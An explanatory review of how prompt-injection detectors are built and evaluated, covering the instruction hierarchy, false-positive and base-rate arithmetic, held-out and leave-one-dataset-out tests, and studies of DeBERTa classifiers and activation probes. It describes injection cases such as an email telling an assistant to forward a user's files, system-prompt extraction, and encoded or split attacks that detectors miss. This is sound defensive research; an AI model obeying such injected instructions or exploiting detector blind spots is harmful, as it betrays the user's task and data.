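# Classifiers for misaligned instructions in prompt injection: how they are trained and tested

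## Prompt injection, its detectors and how they are scored

A prompt injection is text that tries to make an AI system follow instructions other than those of its assigned task. The problem arises because applications built on large language models combine the developer's instructions, the user's request and any fetched documents into one input, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the instructions in that input from the material it should only process. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report, attributes the weakness to this imperfect separation of trusted instructions from untrusted data.

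For example, a user might ask an email assistant to summarize the morning's unread messages. The assistant calls a tool to fetch them, and one message, from a stranger, asks it to forward the user's files to an outside address. The assistant would still be doing its job if it mentioned this request in the summary, but forwarding the files would mean abandoning the user's task for the stranger's, possibly without the user noticing.

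That is an indirect prompt injection, because it sits in content the system reads. A direct one comes from the user. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who tries to misuse a translation service. Researchers disagree about whether to count jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training so that it produces harmful content. Shi and colleagues class them as a kind of direct injection. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) keep the two apart, since a jailbreak need not subvert any application's instructions, and they suspect that detectors which confuse them raise more false alarms. They also treat every message that a user types straight into a chatbot as free of injections, reasoning that there is no application prompt to subvert and that users are unlikely to attack themselves. Benchmarks therefore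 differ in what they count as an attack.

### Where a detector sits and what it receives

A detector is a classifier that decides whether an input contains a prompt injection. In an agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email search or a web browser, the detector usually sits between the tools and the model. According to *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), the detector commonly screens every tool output before it enters the agent's context, and when it flags one, the deployment either drops that output or stops the task and asks a human. This arrangement is attractive because it requires no changes to the agent or the model.

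*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes a layered version, in which a fast first filter passes whatever it flags to a slower second check instead of blocking it. The second check, which could be another language model that reads the conversation, takes about a second per item. A false alarm therefore makes the user lose a task in Liu's arrangement but only adds one more check in the layered one. Kale and Vishwanath later measure this effect in agent runs. Who operates the filter also matters. Jacob and colleagues note that an application's developer has to screen only that application's traffic, whereas a model provider's filter must also let through an enormous volume of ordinary chat.

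Many detectors receive only the text they check. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, for example, is a small language model fine-tuned to score a passage without access to the user's request. Other detectors also receive the user's task. Liu tests two general-purpose language models as judges of this kind. Each reads a tool output alongside the user's request and decides whether the output pushes the assistant to do anything beyond that request.

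A third group of detectors uses the internal computations of the model doing the task. As the model processes text, it computes activations, which are long lists of numbers at each layer, and attention weights, which record how strongly each piece of text draws on each other piece. A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. It adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway, but running it requires access to the model's internals. Probes therefore suit teams that host an open model themselves and companies that make their own. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs such probes on tool outputs in many of its products. Detectors can also use attention weights, which have the further advantage of recording a relation between the tool output and the user's instruction.

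### Which instructions count as attacks

Tool outputs can contain instructions that the user needs. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar-checking tool, which returns advice to simplify complex sentences or to prefer the active voice. This advice is phrased as commands, so a detector that treats every command as an attack will flag it.

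Separating such advice from an attack requires an order of priority. Wallace and colleagues, at OpenAI, proposed that a model should rank the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) above the user prompt, and the user prompt above tool outputs. OpenAI later added a separate developer level between system and user, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* places a "Chain of Command" of this sort at the core of the company's rules for model behavior.

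Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the rule an exact form. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the instructions at level i accept, counting down from the highest priority. At each level,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains anything, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

A lower-priority instruction narrows the model's choice of response only where it is compatible with every instruction above it; otherwise the model ignores it. This rule resolves conflicts, but an injection need not conflict with anything. If the user asks for a summary of the morning's email and an injected instruction asks the model to forward files, a response that does both satisfies both instructions, unless a higher-level instruction forbids forwarding or the user's request is read as excluding whatever it doesn't mention. Wallace and colleagues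 avoid this problem by defining misaligned instructions more broadly, to include those that are merely irrelevant to the higher-priority instruction as well as those that oppose it. A question about fluid dynamics put to a car sales bot is misaligned under this definition.

AlignSentinel turned these ideas into a formal definition for detectors, which classifies an input x by its relation to s, the higher-priority instruction that sets the task. If x contains an instruction that tries to override or redirect s, that instruction is misaligned. If the instruction in x is consistent with s, it is aligned. If x neither reinforces nor contradicts s, it is a non-instruction input, usually plain information. For the writing assistant, the advice about sentences is aligned, a word count is non-instruction input, and an instruction to send the draft to a third party is misaligned and the only attack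 of the three.

The class depends on both x and s. Advice to shorten sentences is aligned when the user has asked for an edit and misaligned when the user has asked for an exact copy. A detector that receives only the text cannot tell which class is correct, however it was trained. It can at most guess from what attacks usually look like.

Some inputs are hard to classify under this definition. Wallace and colleagues treat the stray question to the car-sales bot as misaligned, but Jia and colleagues could count it as non-instruction input, since it neither reinforces nor contradicts the system prompt. When Wallace and colleagues built their training data, they also assumed that any instruction in a tool output is misaligned, which would include instructions from the grammar tool. Instructions meant for people can read like injections too, but Kale and Vishwanath hold that an email asking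 its readers to bring a laptop to a meeting is not an injection. Some real injections barely look like instructions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* that more than 90% of the injected prompts hidden in job applicants' resumes used no explicit instruction.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most detectors give each input a score, often between 0 and 1, and flag it when the score passes a threshold. The usual default is 0.5. With the threshold in place there are two ways to be right and two ways to be wrong, and the standard measures are ratios among the four counts:

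- False-positive rate (FPR): the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags.
- False-negative rate (FNR): the share of attacks that it misses.
- Recall, or true-positive rate: the share of attacks that it catches, so 1 − FNR.
- Precision: the share of its alarms that are right.

Aligned instructions and non-instruction inputs both count as harmless here. Two common summary figures are accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector classifies correctly, and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

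Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so neither recall nor FPR means much without the other. Rewording a language-model judge's prompt can also change both rates. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares four wordings on about 10,000 inputs, and the results ranged from 11% of indirect injections caught with an FPR of 1.4% to 93% caught with an FPR of 18.9%.

AUC, also written AUROC, measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 means every attack scores above every harmless input. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes a ranking view of a detector, which AUC captures, from a deployment view, in which the detector must allow or block inputs under a limit on false positives.

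A detector can have a perfect AUC and still catch no attacks at its default threshold. This would happen, for example, if every harmless input scored below 0.1, every attack scored between 0.2 and 0.4, and the threshold were 0.5. Less extreme cases occur in practice. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), a detector with a higher AUC than either of two Prompt Guard models still missed 64.9% of attacks at its default threshold, while the Prompt Guard models missed more than 90% at theirs.

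A high AUC can mislead in the other direction too. If 1% of harmless inputs score above every attack and the other 99% score below every attack, the AUC is 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch any attack also flags that 1%. This may be too many false alarms for a filter on heavy traffic.

For these reasons, a number of researchers report recall at a fixed FPR, commonly 1%, which requires finding the threshold that gives that rate. *PVDetector* (2026) sets its threshold so that the detector flags at most one of 100 randomly sampled harmless queries, then tests on the rest. Keeping the two sets separate is sound practice, but 100 queries is a small sample for estimating so low a rate. Liu chooses the threshold on the same harmless inputs used for the test, and acknowledges that this favors the detectors, since anyone deploying a detector must choose the threshold in advance.

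### Why a small false-positive rate can be too large

A detector with a recall of 95% and an FPR of 1% can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If an agent service uses it to screen 1,000,000 tool outputs, of which 1,000 carry attacks, it catches 950 attacks and misses 50. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless outputs, which adds 9,990 false alarms. Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or 8.7%, are correct.

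Most of the alarms are false because attacks are rare, so even a low FPR produces many false alarms across the much larger number of harmless inputs. For even half of its alarms to be right at the same recall, the detector would need an FPR of about 0.095%, a tenth of its current rate. Jacob and colleagues score detectors at an FPR of 0.1% because of this problem. At that setting, their own detector caught 65.3% of the attacks in their benchmark, while the original Prompt Guard caught 9.4%. In the imaginary service, 65.3% recall would mean 653 true alarms and 999 false ones. About two in five alarms would be right, but the detector would miss about a third of the attacks.

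Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector and, in *PIDS-Bench*, calculated its precision for two mixes of harmless inputs and attacks, using the same threshold for both. Precision was 0.893 with 90 harmless inputs for every 10 attacks, but only 0.070 with 999 harmless inputs for every attack.

The frequency of attacks varies a good deal by source. Zhang and colleagues found hidden injections in roughly 1% of about 200,000 real resumes. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, checked the matches by hand, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. Their figure is a lower bound, because the search misses injections that contain none of those phrases. The table applies the detector from the example (95% recall, 1% FPR) to a million inputs at each rate.

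| Share of inputs with an attack | Attacks per million | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (resumes, Zhang and colleagues) | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 (the example) | 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 124,000 (web pages, Khodayari and colleagues) | about 8 | 7 or 8 | about 10,000 | under 0.1% |

A targeted agent may meet attacks far more often than the rate on random web pages suggests. Attack rates vary so widely that precision, accuracy and F1 are of little use to a buyer unless the attack rate is also given. In the test mixture of *From Detection to Decision*, 88.2% of the inputs are attacks, so a rule that flagged everything would reach a precision of 88.2% and an F1 of about 0.94. According to the paper, its pooled figures describe only that mixture, not any natural one. Recall, FPR and AUC do not change merely because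 the proportion of attacks does, which is the main reason to prefer them when comparing detectors.

False alarms also accumulate within a task. If an agent reads ten tool outputs per task, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, nearly 10% of its tasks will have at least one. Where a single flagged output stops the task, users will see that share of their tasks stopped by mistake.

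An attack that the detector misses can still fail, because the model behind the detector may ignore the injected text. When Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials with 13 models on injections from the web, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted. A detector's FNR and a system's ASR can therefore differ widely on the same attacks.

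### What different tests measure

All of these numbers depend on which examples go into the test. The easiest way to get a test set is a random pooled split, which mixes all the examples and divides them at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets then contain examples from the same sources and the same attack families (groups of attacks that share a technique or form, such as encoded text or claims of authority). *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) points out that prompts with similar wording or from one template can end up in both sets. A good score on this kind of test shows that the detector recognizes new examples from the sources and attack families it was trained on.

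To test whether a detector recognizes a new attack technique, the tester keeps one attack family out of training and uses it only for testing, which makes it a held-out attack family. The harmless text may still come from sources used in training. Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) changes those sources too. The tester trains on all datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. This measures how well a detector handles material that other people collected in a different way.

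A detector may pass the easier test and fail the harder ones because it has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the detector is meant to recognize. Akhi names two likely shortcuts: injected instructions that keep appearing at similar positions in the input, and attack vocabulary that occurs mostly in malicious examples. Kale and Vishwanath observe that if the training and test sets share a shortcut, performance on held-out examples will still look good.

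Two kinds of test example check whether a detector relies on shortcuts. A hard negative is a harmless example that resembles an attack, such as a programming question about how to ignore whitespace. Researchers call it over-defense when a detector flags such an example because of the resemblance. A counterfactual pair is two examples that differ only in the feature that decides the label, here the injection. Kale and Vishwanath, for instance, pair the moment just after an agent reads an attack with the same moment in the same task without the attack. If the detector flags both, it is responding to something other than the injection.

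The tests described so far use fixed attacks. An adaptive attack is one the attacker revises in response to the defense. Tests with adaptive attacks measure how well a detector withstands someone who is trying to evade it specifically, and Shi and colleagues consider them necessary for a realistic picture of how much protection a defense gives. Liu uses only fixed attacks from public benchmarks and therefore describes the resulting detection rates as upper bounds.

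## One dataset split in two ways

Random splits tend to overstate how well a model will do, in other fields as well as in security. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) found that random splits consistently overestimated performance on new samples across a range of language tasks. *Splytters* (2026), which presents a software library for making harder splits, gives a toy example using points that form two interlocking crescents. One type of classifier reached 98% accuracy on a random split, but between 59% and 91% on five splits designed to make the test points unlike the training points.

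Akhi ran this comparison for prompt injection by fine-tuning DeBERTa-v3-base, a pretrained Microsoft language model that several published detectors also start from. With identical settings, the classifier scored 100.0% on a random split and 75.5% when the test included three attack types absent from training. Both figures are averages over three runs.

### The prompts and the two test sets

The dataset consists of 5,441 synthetic prompts in 16 categories, 2,813 of them malicious and 2,628 benign. In total, 3,433 of the prompts imitate those of an application, giving a task such as summarizing or translating and then a short document in quotation marks. Akhi built them from 12 task templates and 48 documents on everyday subjects such as schedules and invoices. The documents contain no instructions of their own. Akhi adds one clause to each prompt, either inside the quoted document or after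 it, and labels the prompt by the clause's intent. A request to reveal the system prompt is malicious in either place. Benign clauses include a request inside the document for its human readers to correct a due date, and a request after the document to keep the reply brief.

Akhi calls this design position-neutral because an instruction's position should not reveal its label. This can be checked with a rule that ignores the text and labels every clause inside the document malicious and every clause after it benign. The rule correctly labels the 1,010 malicious clauses inside and the 858 benign ones after, or 1,868 of the 3,433 prompts (54.4%), which is slightly better than a coin toss. The benign clauses also reuse verbs typical of attacks. The other 2,008 prompts are mostly standalone attacks, such as claims of authority, and ordinary questions and requests.

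For the harder split, Akhi kept three types of attack out of training: obfuscation (encoded or otherwise disguised text), payload splitting (an instruction broken into pieces) and attacks in other languages. The test set also has its own documents, attack lines and benign clauses. Of its 1,229 prompts, 811 are attacks, and 488 of those are of the withheld types. The training set contains the remaining 4,212 prompts.

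The random split uses only those 4,212. Akhi set aside a tenth of them for testing and trained on the rest, so the withheld types appear on neither side of the random split. The two versions of the classifier therefore learned from almost the same data and differ mainly in what they were tested on. The random split's test set has familiar attack types in familiar phrasing, while the other has new types, new phrasing and a larger share of attacks (66% against about 48%). The gap of nearly 25 points reflects both the loss of template overlap and a harder set of attacks, and we can't tell from the two totals alone how much each contributed.

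In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts share their first 50 characters with a training prompt, and Akhi thinks this overlap may contribute to the perfect score. But about two thirds of the pool opens with one of the 12 task templates, regardless of label, so many of these matches probably do little to help a classifier predict the label. Repeated attack lines are more likely to help.

### Where the errors fall

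The two effects are easier to separate in the results by category. These results come from three repeat runs, which averaged 75.3%. The last column gives the results of ProtectAI v2, a published detector that Akhi tested on the same prompts without retraining it.

| Category in the harder test | Prompts | Correct, fine-tuned classifier | Correct, ProtectAI v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation (withheld) | 300 | 18.2% | 100.0% |
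| Payload splitting (withheld) | 180 | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Attacks in other languages (withheld) | 8 | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Injection inside the document | 190 | 100.0% | 78.9% |
| Injection after the document | 133 | 100.0% | 80.5% |
| Harmless instruction inside the document | 161 | 78.5% | 95.7% |
| Harmless instruction after the document | 161 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Harmless questions | 68 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
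| Hard negatives | 20 | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| Harmless prompts in other languages | 8 | 100.0% | 62.5% |

The fine-tuned classifier caught every injection of a familiar type, even though the documents and attack lines were new. Removing the textual overlap between training and test data therefore had no measurable effect on attack detection, and every miss came from a withheld type. The new wording did cause false alarms, all of them on harmless instructions inside documents, where the classifier flagged about 35 of 161.

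Obfuscated prompts accounted for about 245 of the roughly 303 errors. Without the 300 obfuscated prompts, accuracy would be about 94%. With twice as many, and the same detection rate, it would be about 64%. The 75.5% overall accuracy therefore depends largely on how well the classifier detects one type of attack and how many examples of it the test contains. Payload splitting was also absent from training, but the classifier caught most of it. The sample in other languages is too small to support any conclusion.

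### More data, larger models and 24 examples

Akhi next varied one factor at a time. Accuracy was 76.2% with a quarter of the training data, 72.0% with half and 75.5% with all of it. Runs with identical settings differ by two or three points, so there is no trend. But the extra data came from the same generator, so the comparison can't show whether more varied data would help.

Larger models did not consistently do better either. The smallest version of DeBERTa-v3 averaged 80.4% and the next size up averaged 73.2%, but both varied by about ten points between runs. With three runs per size, only a very large effect would have been detectable.

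Adding examples of the attacks missing from training made a much larger difference. Akhi moved some of the obfuscation and payload-splitting prompts into training and tested on the rest and all 418 harmless prompts. Accuracy was 66.7% with none of these attacks in training and 96.5% with 24 of them, or 5% of those available. Using 48 or 120 brought no further gain.

The obfuscated prompts combine only six lead-in phrases with five encodings, so the classifier could have memorized these templates. To check, Akhi drew the 24 examples from half of the lead-ins and two of the encodings, restricted the payload-splitting examples in a similar way, and tested on attacks that shared none of these components. Accuracy still rose from 80.6% to 97.6%, and the classifier caught every attack in all three runs, so it had learned something more general than the templates.

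The classifier's results on another 200 prompts showed what it had learned. These prompts use encodings and split structures that are absent from the dataset, and half contain a malicious instruction while the other half contain a harmless one.

| Prompts in new structures (50 of each) | Correct without the 24 examples | Correct with them | Correct, ProtectAI v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, malicious | 23.3% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
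| Encoded, harmless | 92.0% | 9.3% | 12.0% |
| Split, malicious | 96.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Split, harmless | 76.7% | 35.3% | 88.0% |

With the 24 examples in training, the classifier flags nearly every encoded prompt. Correct decisions on harmless encoded prompts fell from 92.0% to 9.3%, and accuracy over all 200 prompts fell from 72% to about 60%. The training data contained no harmless prompts in these forms, so the classifier learned to flag prompts by their form. This problem could not show up in the test that produced 96.5%, because none of that test's 418 harmless prompts is encoded or split.

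Whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on the inputs. Flagging all encoded text might be fine when screening typed customer questions, but harmless encodings are common in the web pages and raw emails that an agent reads. Akhi plans to add benign examples with encoded and split structures, which would at least remove the perfect correlation between form and label.

### An always-malicious rule and the published detectors

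A rule that calls every prompt malicious has an accuracy of 66.0% on the harder test and an F1 of 79.5%, which is higher than the fine-tuned classifier's 77.9%. The reason lies in the formula, which *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* gives as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of attacks missed. Harmless prompts that a detector correctly passes do not appear in it. The rule has 811 catches, 418 false alarms and no misses. The classifier averages 533 catches, 24 false alarms and 278 misses, and it gets no credit for the 394 harmless prompts it let through.

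If only a tenth of the inputs were attacks, and the classifier kept the same recall and FPR, its F1 would be about 60% and the rule's about 18%. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) prefer the MCC, a correlation between true and predicted labels that is high only when a classifier does well on true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The fine-tuned classifier's MCC is about 0.57, and a rule that always gives the same answer scores 0 by convention.

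A detector published by the company deepset comes close to such a rule. It caught every attack in the harder test but also flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts, for an F1 of 83.0%. That is higher than the fine-tuned classifier's F1, so an operator choosing by F1 would pick the deepset detector and get false alarms on about four in five harmless inputs.

ProtectAI v2 did best, with 93.6% accuracy and an F1 of 95.0%. This doesn't establish that it generalizes to new attacks where the fine-tuned classifier fails, because an attack type is held out only relative to a particular training set, and nobody outside the company can check whether obfuscation was new to ProtectAI v2. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes the training data as a mixture of more than 20 public datasets and injections written from research papers, security competitions and user feedback.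 In *Details of training dataset(s)*, timesler, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, asked for more information, and the company replied that it balances transparency against confidentiality.

The errors also suggest that the two classifiers cover different types of injection. ProtectAI v2 beat the fine-tuned classifier on all three withheld types but did worse on both types that the fine-tuned classifier had trained on. Its perfect score on obfuscation is less impressive because it also flagged 88% of harmless encoded prompts.

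ProtectAI v2's accuracy also varies with the test. Protect AI reports 99.93% on its own evaluation set and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets the classifier had not trained on. Recall hardly changed, but precision fell from 99.92% to 91.59%, so most of the additional errors were false alarms. On a public set of human-written prompts, Akhi found that its errors were all missed injections. It passed all 56 legitimate prompts but caught only 36.7% of the 60 injections. The fine-tuned classifier caught 22.2%. The deepset detector caught 98.3%, but it had trained on another part of the same collection.

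Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found a similar spread with the threshold held constant. He set ProtectAI v2 and two Prompt Guard 2 models to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one public dataset, then applied the same thresholds to other kinds of attack. FNRs ranged from 1% to 97%. All three detectors did poorly when an injection inside a document asked for a harmless change to the form of the model's output, such as translating the answer.

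### Other tests with withheld attacks

Withholding an attack type does not always reduce performance this much. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained a classifier on jailbreaks, leaving out one of five types each time. Recall on the omitted type ranged from 92% to 100%. It was lowest for appeals to ethics, which resemble the other types least, and highest for two types that belong to the same larger group. Leakage may explain some of this success. A model with just over 80% accuracy assigned most of the type labels, so some prompts of the omitted type probably stayed in the training data.

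Attack families can also share a cue that has little to do with what makes them attacks. *Escalate or Close* (2026) reports an example from the older field of attacks on websites. In four of six held-out families, between 70% and 99% of the attacks contained a run of encoded spaces, which occurred in only 0.1% of benign requests. A simple model of character sequences, whose training data also contained this run, detected each held-out family with an AUC between 0.92 and 1.00.

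*The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates two factors that the random and harder splits above vary together. Its detector, LeakGauge, detects attempts to make a model disclose its hidden system prompt. The researchers withheld 30% of the system prompts and 30% of the attack templates, then tested LeakGauge with new system prompts, new attack templates or both. One variant uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the last 20 tokens (words or word fragments) of the input, so it depends heavily on how a request is worded. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this variant's AUC was 0.954 with nothing new, 0.961 with new system prompts and 0.611 with new attack templates.

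The main version appends a sentence saying that the model will disclose its system prompt, then measures the probability the model assigns to each word of that sentence. Its AUC on new attacks was 0.977. The attacks and the split were the same, so a detector's input can matter as much as its training examples. However, the harmless queries in training and in every test came from a single collection of questions.

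AdvGuard, introduced in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. It is meant to catch attackers who extract a system prompt over many queries. It links each query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough, and the linked queries gradually form groups. A statistical test picks out groups whose total similarity is unusually high, and a neural network classifies these groups from the strength and arrangement of their links.

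Nayan and colleagues withheld each of four attack families from training in turn. Mean recall on the withheld family was 99.98%, with no false positives. This is good evidence that the network does not depend on features specific to one attack tool. However, all four families produce many related queries in pursuit of one goal, which is the pattern AdvGuard is designed to detect. Each withheld family therefore still shared this pattern with the training families, even though its details were new.

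The benign prompts were even less new. Nayan and colleagues split them 70/20/10 into training, validation and test sets, so no prompt appears twice, but they report no benign source that they kept out of training. A classifier that had learned only to recognize those benign sources, and flagged everything else, would catch every attack from any withheld family and raise no false alarms, which is almost exactly the reported result. There is no sign that AdvGuard works this way, but a test that withholds only attacks cannot rule it out. Such a test measures recall on new attacks but not the FPR on unfamiliar benign text, which LODO can measure.

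AdvGuard's recall was 100% with the LeakAgent family withheld, but between 94.09% and 99.51% on LeakAgent in the main tests, which mix attacks into streams of ordinary queries at a ratio of one to nine. Withholding a family should not make it easier to catch, so the family-out test was probably easier in other ways. It scored ready-made groups of queries, half of them attacks, whereas the main tests ran the whole system on a stream. The FPR reached 3.4% across the main tests and was 10.11% in a separate test on jailbreaks.

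## Eighteen datasets, each left out in turn

Max Fomin of the security company Zenity applied leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) to 18 public datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie*. His classifier for the language model Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 on random splits and 0.912 under LODO, a gap of 8.4 points. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, covered only this model. A later revision added Gemma-3-27B and two sizes of Qwen-3.5. Across the four models, the gap ranges from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

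### The datasets and the probe

The datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin's malicious class is broader than prompt injection. It includes indirect injections in emails, code, tables and tool outputs, as well as jailbreaks, plain requests for harmful content and attempts to extract a password. Most of the benign prompts come from the archived emails of Enron, a former US energy company, and from four collections of ordinary questions and instructions.

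The classifier is a probe. Fomin runs each prompt through the language model and records the final layer's activations at the end of the user's message. This gives a list h of 4,096 numbers, which a logistic regression turns into a score:

P(malicious) = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the coefficients w, one for each number in h, and the constant b. The function σ maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. Fomin chose simple classifiers so that differences in the results would reflect the test method rather than the detector's design. He lists needing access to activations as a limitation, because users of a closed model would have to run a smaller open model alongside it.

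For datasets D₁ to D_K, the LODO result for each dataset is

LODOᵢ = Metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ),

where f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and the metric can be accuracy or AUC. Fomin merges the smallest dataset into another with the same system prompt, so K is 17. Training 17 logistic regressions is cheap, but he notes that the procedure may cost too much for detectors that need expensive fine-tuning. The comparison figure of 0.996 comes from five-fold cross-validation, which divides the pool at random into five parts and tests each part with a classifier trained on the other four.

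### Accuracy on each left-out dataset

Six datasets have an official test portion. For each of them, a probe trained on the rest of the dataset can be compared with one trained on none of it.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
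| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The deepset test portion has only 116 prompts, so its gap is about three prompts. The larger gaps are much too large to be due to chance. On Enron, where every error is a false alarm, the FPR rises from 0.8% to 17.4%. An operator relying on the first figure would expect about one false alarm in 125 emails but get more than one in six.

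The FPR was much lower on other benign sources. It was 0.4% on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, and 6.5% over all the benign datasets. Overlap between datasets may explain some of these low rates, because Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact duplicates in another dataset. All the duplicates were benign prompts shared between benign-only datasets, so when one of these datasets is left out, some of its text can still appear in the training data. Fomin expects that removing the duplicates would, if anything, widen the gap between random splits and LODO.

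Results varied more within a type of attack than between types. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct requests for harmful content, but the probe caught 90.8% of the first and 42.8% of the second. It caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent, which appear in tool outputs, and 71.4% of those in LLMail-Inject, a set of emails from a public contest. Fomin also left out all the indirect-injection datasets at once. Average accuracy on them was 61.6%, compared with 62.3% when he left them out one at a time, so training on the other indirect-injection datasets barely helped the probe on the one left out.

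These figures depend strongly on which layer of the model the probe reads. Accuracy on BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions embedded in emails, tables and code, was 63.1% at the final layer and 14.2% six layers earlier. Results also varied by model, with recall on InjecAgent ranging from 0% with the smallest Qwen model to 100% with Gemma. For the models added in the revision, Fomin chose the layer by its overall LODO performance, so their LODO results are somewhat optimistic.

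Part of the loss may also come from disagreement over what counts as an attack. A probe that had learned to recognize injections could reasonably give a low score to a direct request for harmful content. Biswas dropped many of BIPIA's categories from his study because the injected text only asks for something like a book recommendation, and he thinks a detector is arguably right to score that low too. LODO counts the low score as an error in all these cases.

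### How a classifier can learn the source

Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign. Every prompt in Mosscap, for example, is an attempt to extract a password and comes with the same system prompt. A classifier that recognizes this system prompt can label the whole dataset correctly without using anything the user wrote. Similarly, a classifier can label Enron benign from its office email formatting alone.

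Given the class proportions in *When Benchmarks Lie*, a classifier that identified each prompt's source and used no other information about the prompt would be about 90% accurate. It would be right on every prompt in the single-class datasets, which make up 61% of the pool, and could predict the more common label in each of the others. If it scored each prompt by the malicious share of its source, its AUC would be about 0.97, higher than the real probe's 0.912 under LODO.

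Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. That classifier used a processed form of the activations. With the raw activations that the main probe uses, accuracy was still 89.1%.

This shows that the shortcut is available, but the attack classifier might not use it. Biswas trained a detector on direct prompts from deepset, and it flagged nearly every document from outside that dataset, so it was detecting unfamiliar text rather than injections. But he could also separate deepset's attacks almost perfectly from those in each of three other test sets, including a set of jailbreaks on which published detectors did well. Datasets can therefore be easy to tell apart without causing a detector to fail.

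Fomin reports an average gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both labels, with a range from 3.4 to 22.2, which suggests that single-class datasets are not the only problem. Adding BIPIA, which is 95.3% malicious, raises the average to 41.1 points, but this figure does not fit the main results. With an accuracy of 63.1% on BIPIA, the classifier can have lost at most 37 points there, and an average weighted by dataset size could then reach only about 21. The 41.1 figure, and perhaps the 12.5, may come from a different version of the classifier.

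The table above gives firmer evidence because Jayavibhav and Qualifire, which lose 25.4 and 18.0 points, are both mixed. However, the training pool contained single-class datasets in both cases, so the probe could have learned shortcuts from them that caused errors on the mixed ones.

### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin looked for such shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that re-expresses activations as a much longer list of features, each of which ideally corresponds to a concept a person could name. This one has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active for any one token. He trained a logistic regression on these features and examined the 50 most important.

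His measure, coefficient retention, asks how much of a feature's coefficient survives when any one dataset is missing from training. If wⱼ is the coefficient of feature j with all datasets present, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its coefficient without dataset i, then

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ ).

Here is an example with three invented features and three datasets, A, B and C.

| Feature | All datasets | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
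|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override wording | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| Password talk | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| Email layout | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 | −0.4 | −0.20 |

The coefficient for override wording never falls below 90% of its value with all eighteen datasets, so the feature predicts attacks whichever one is left out. The coefficient for password talk drops to nearly zero without dataset B. The coefficient for email layout changes sign without dataset C, so in the remaining data that feature predicts a benign label.

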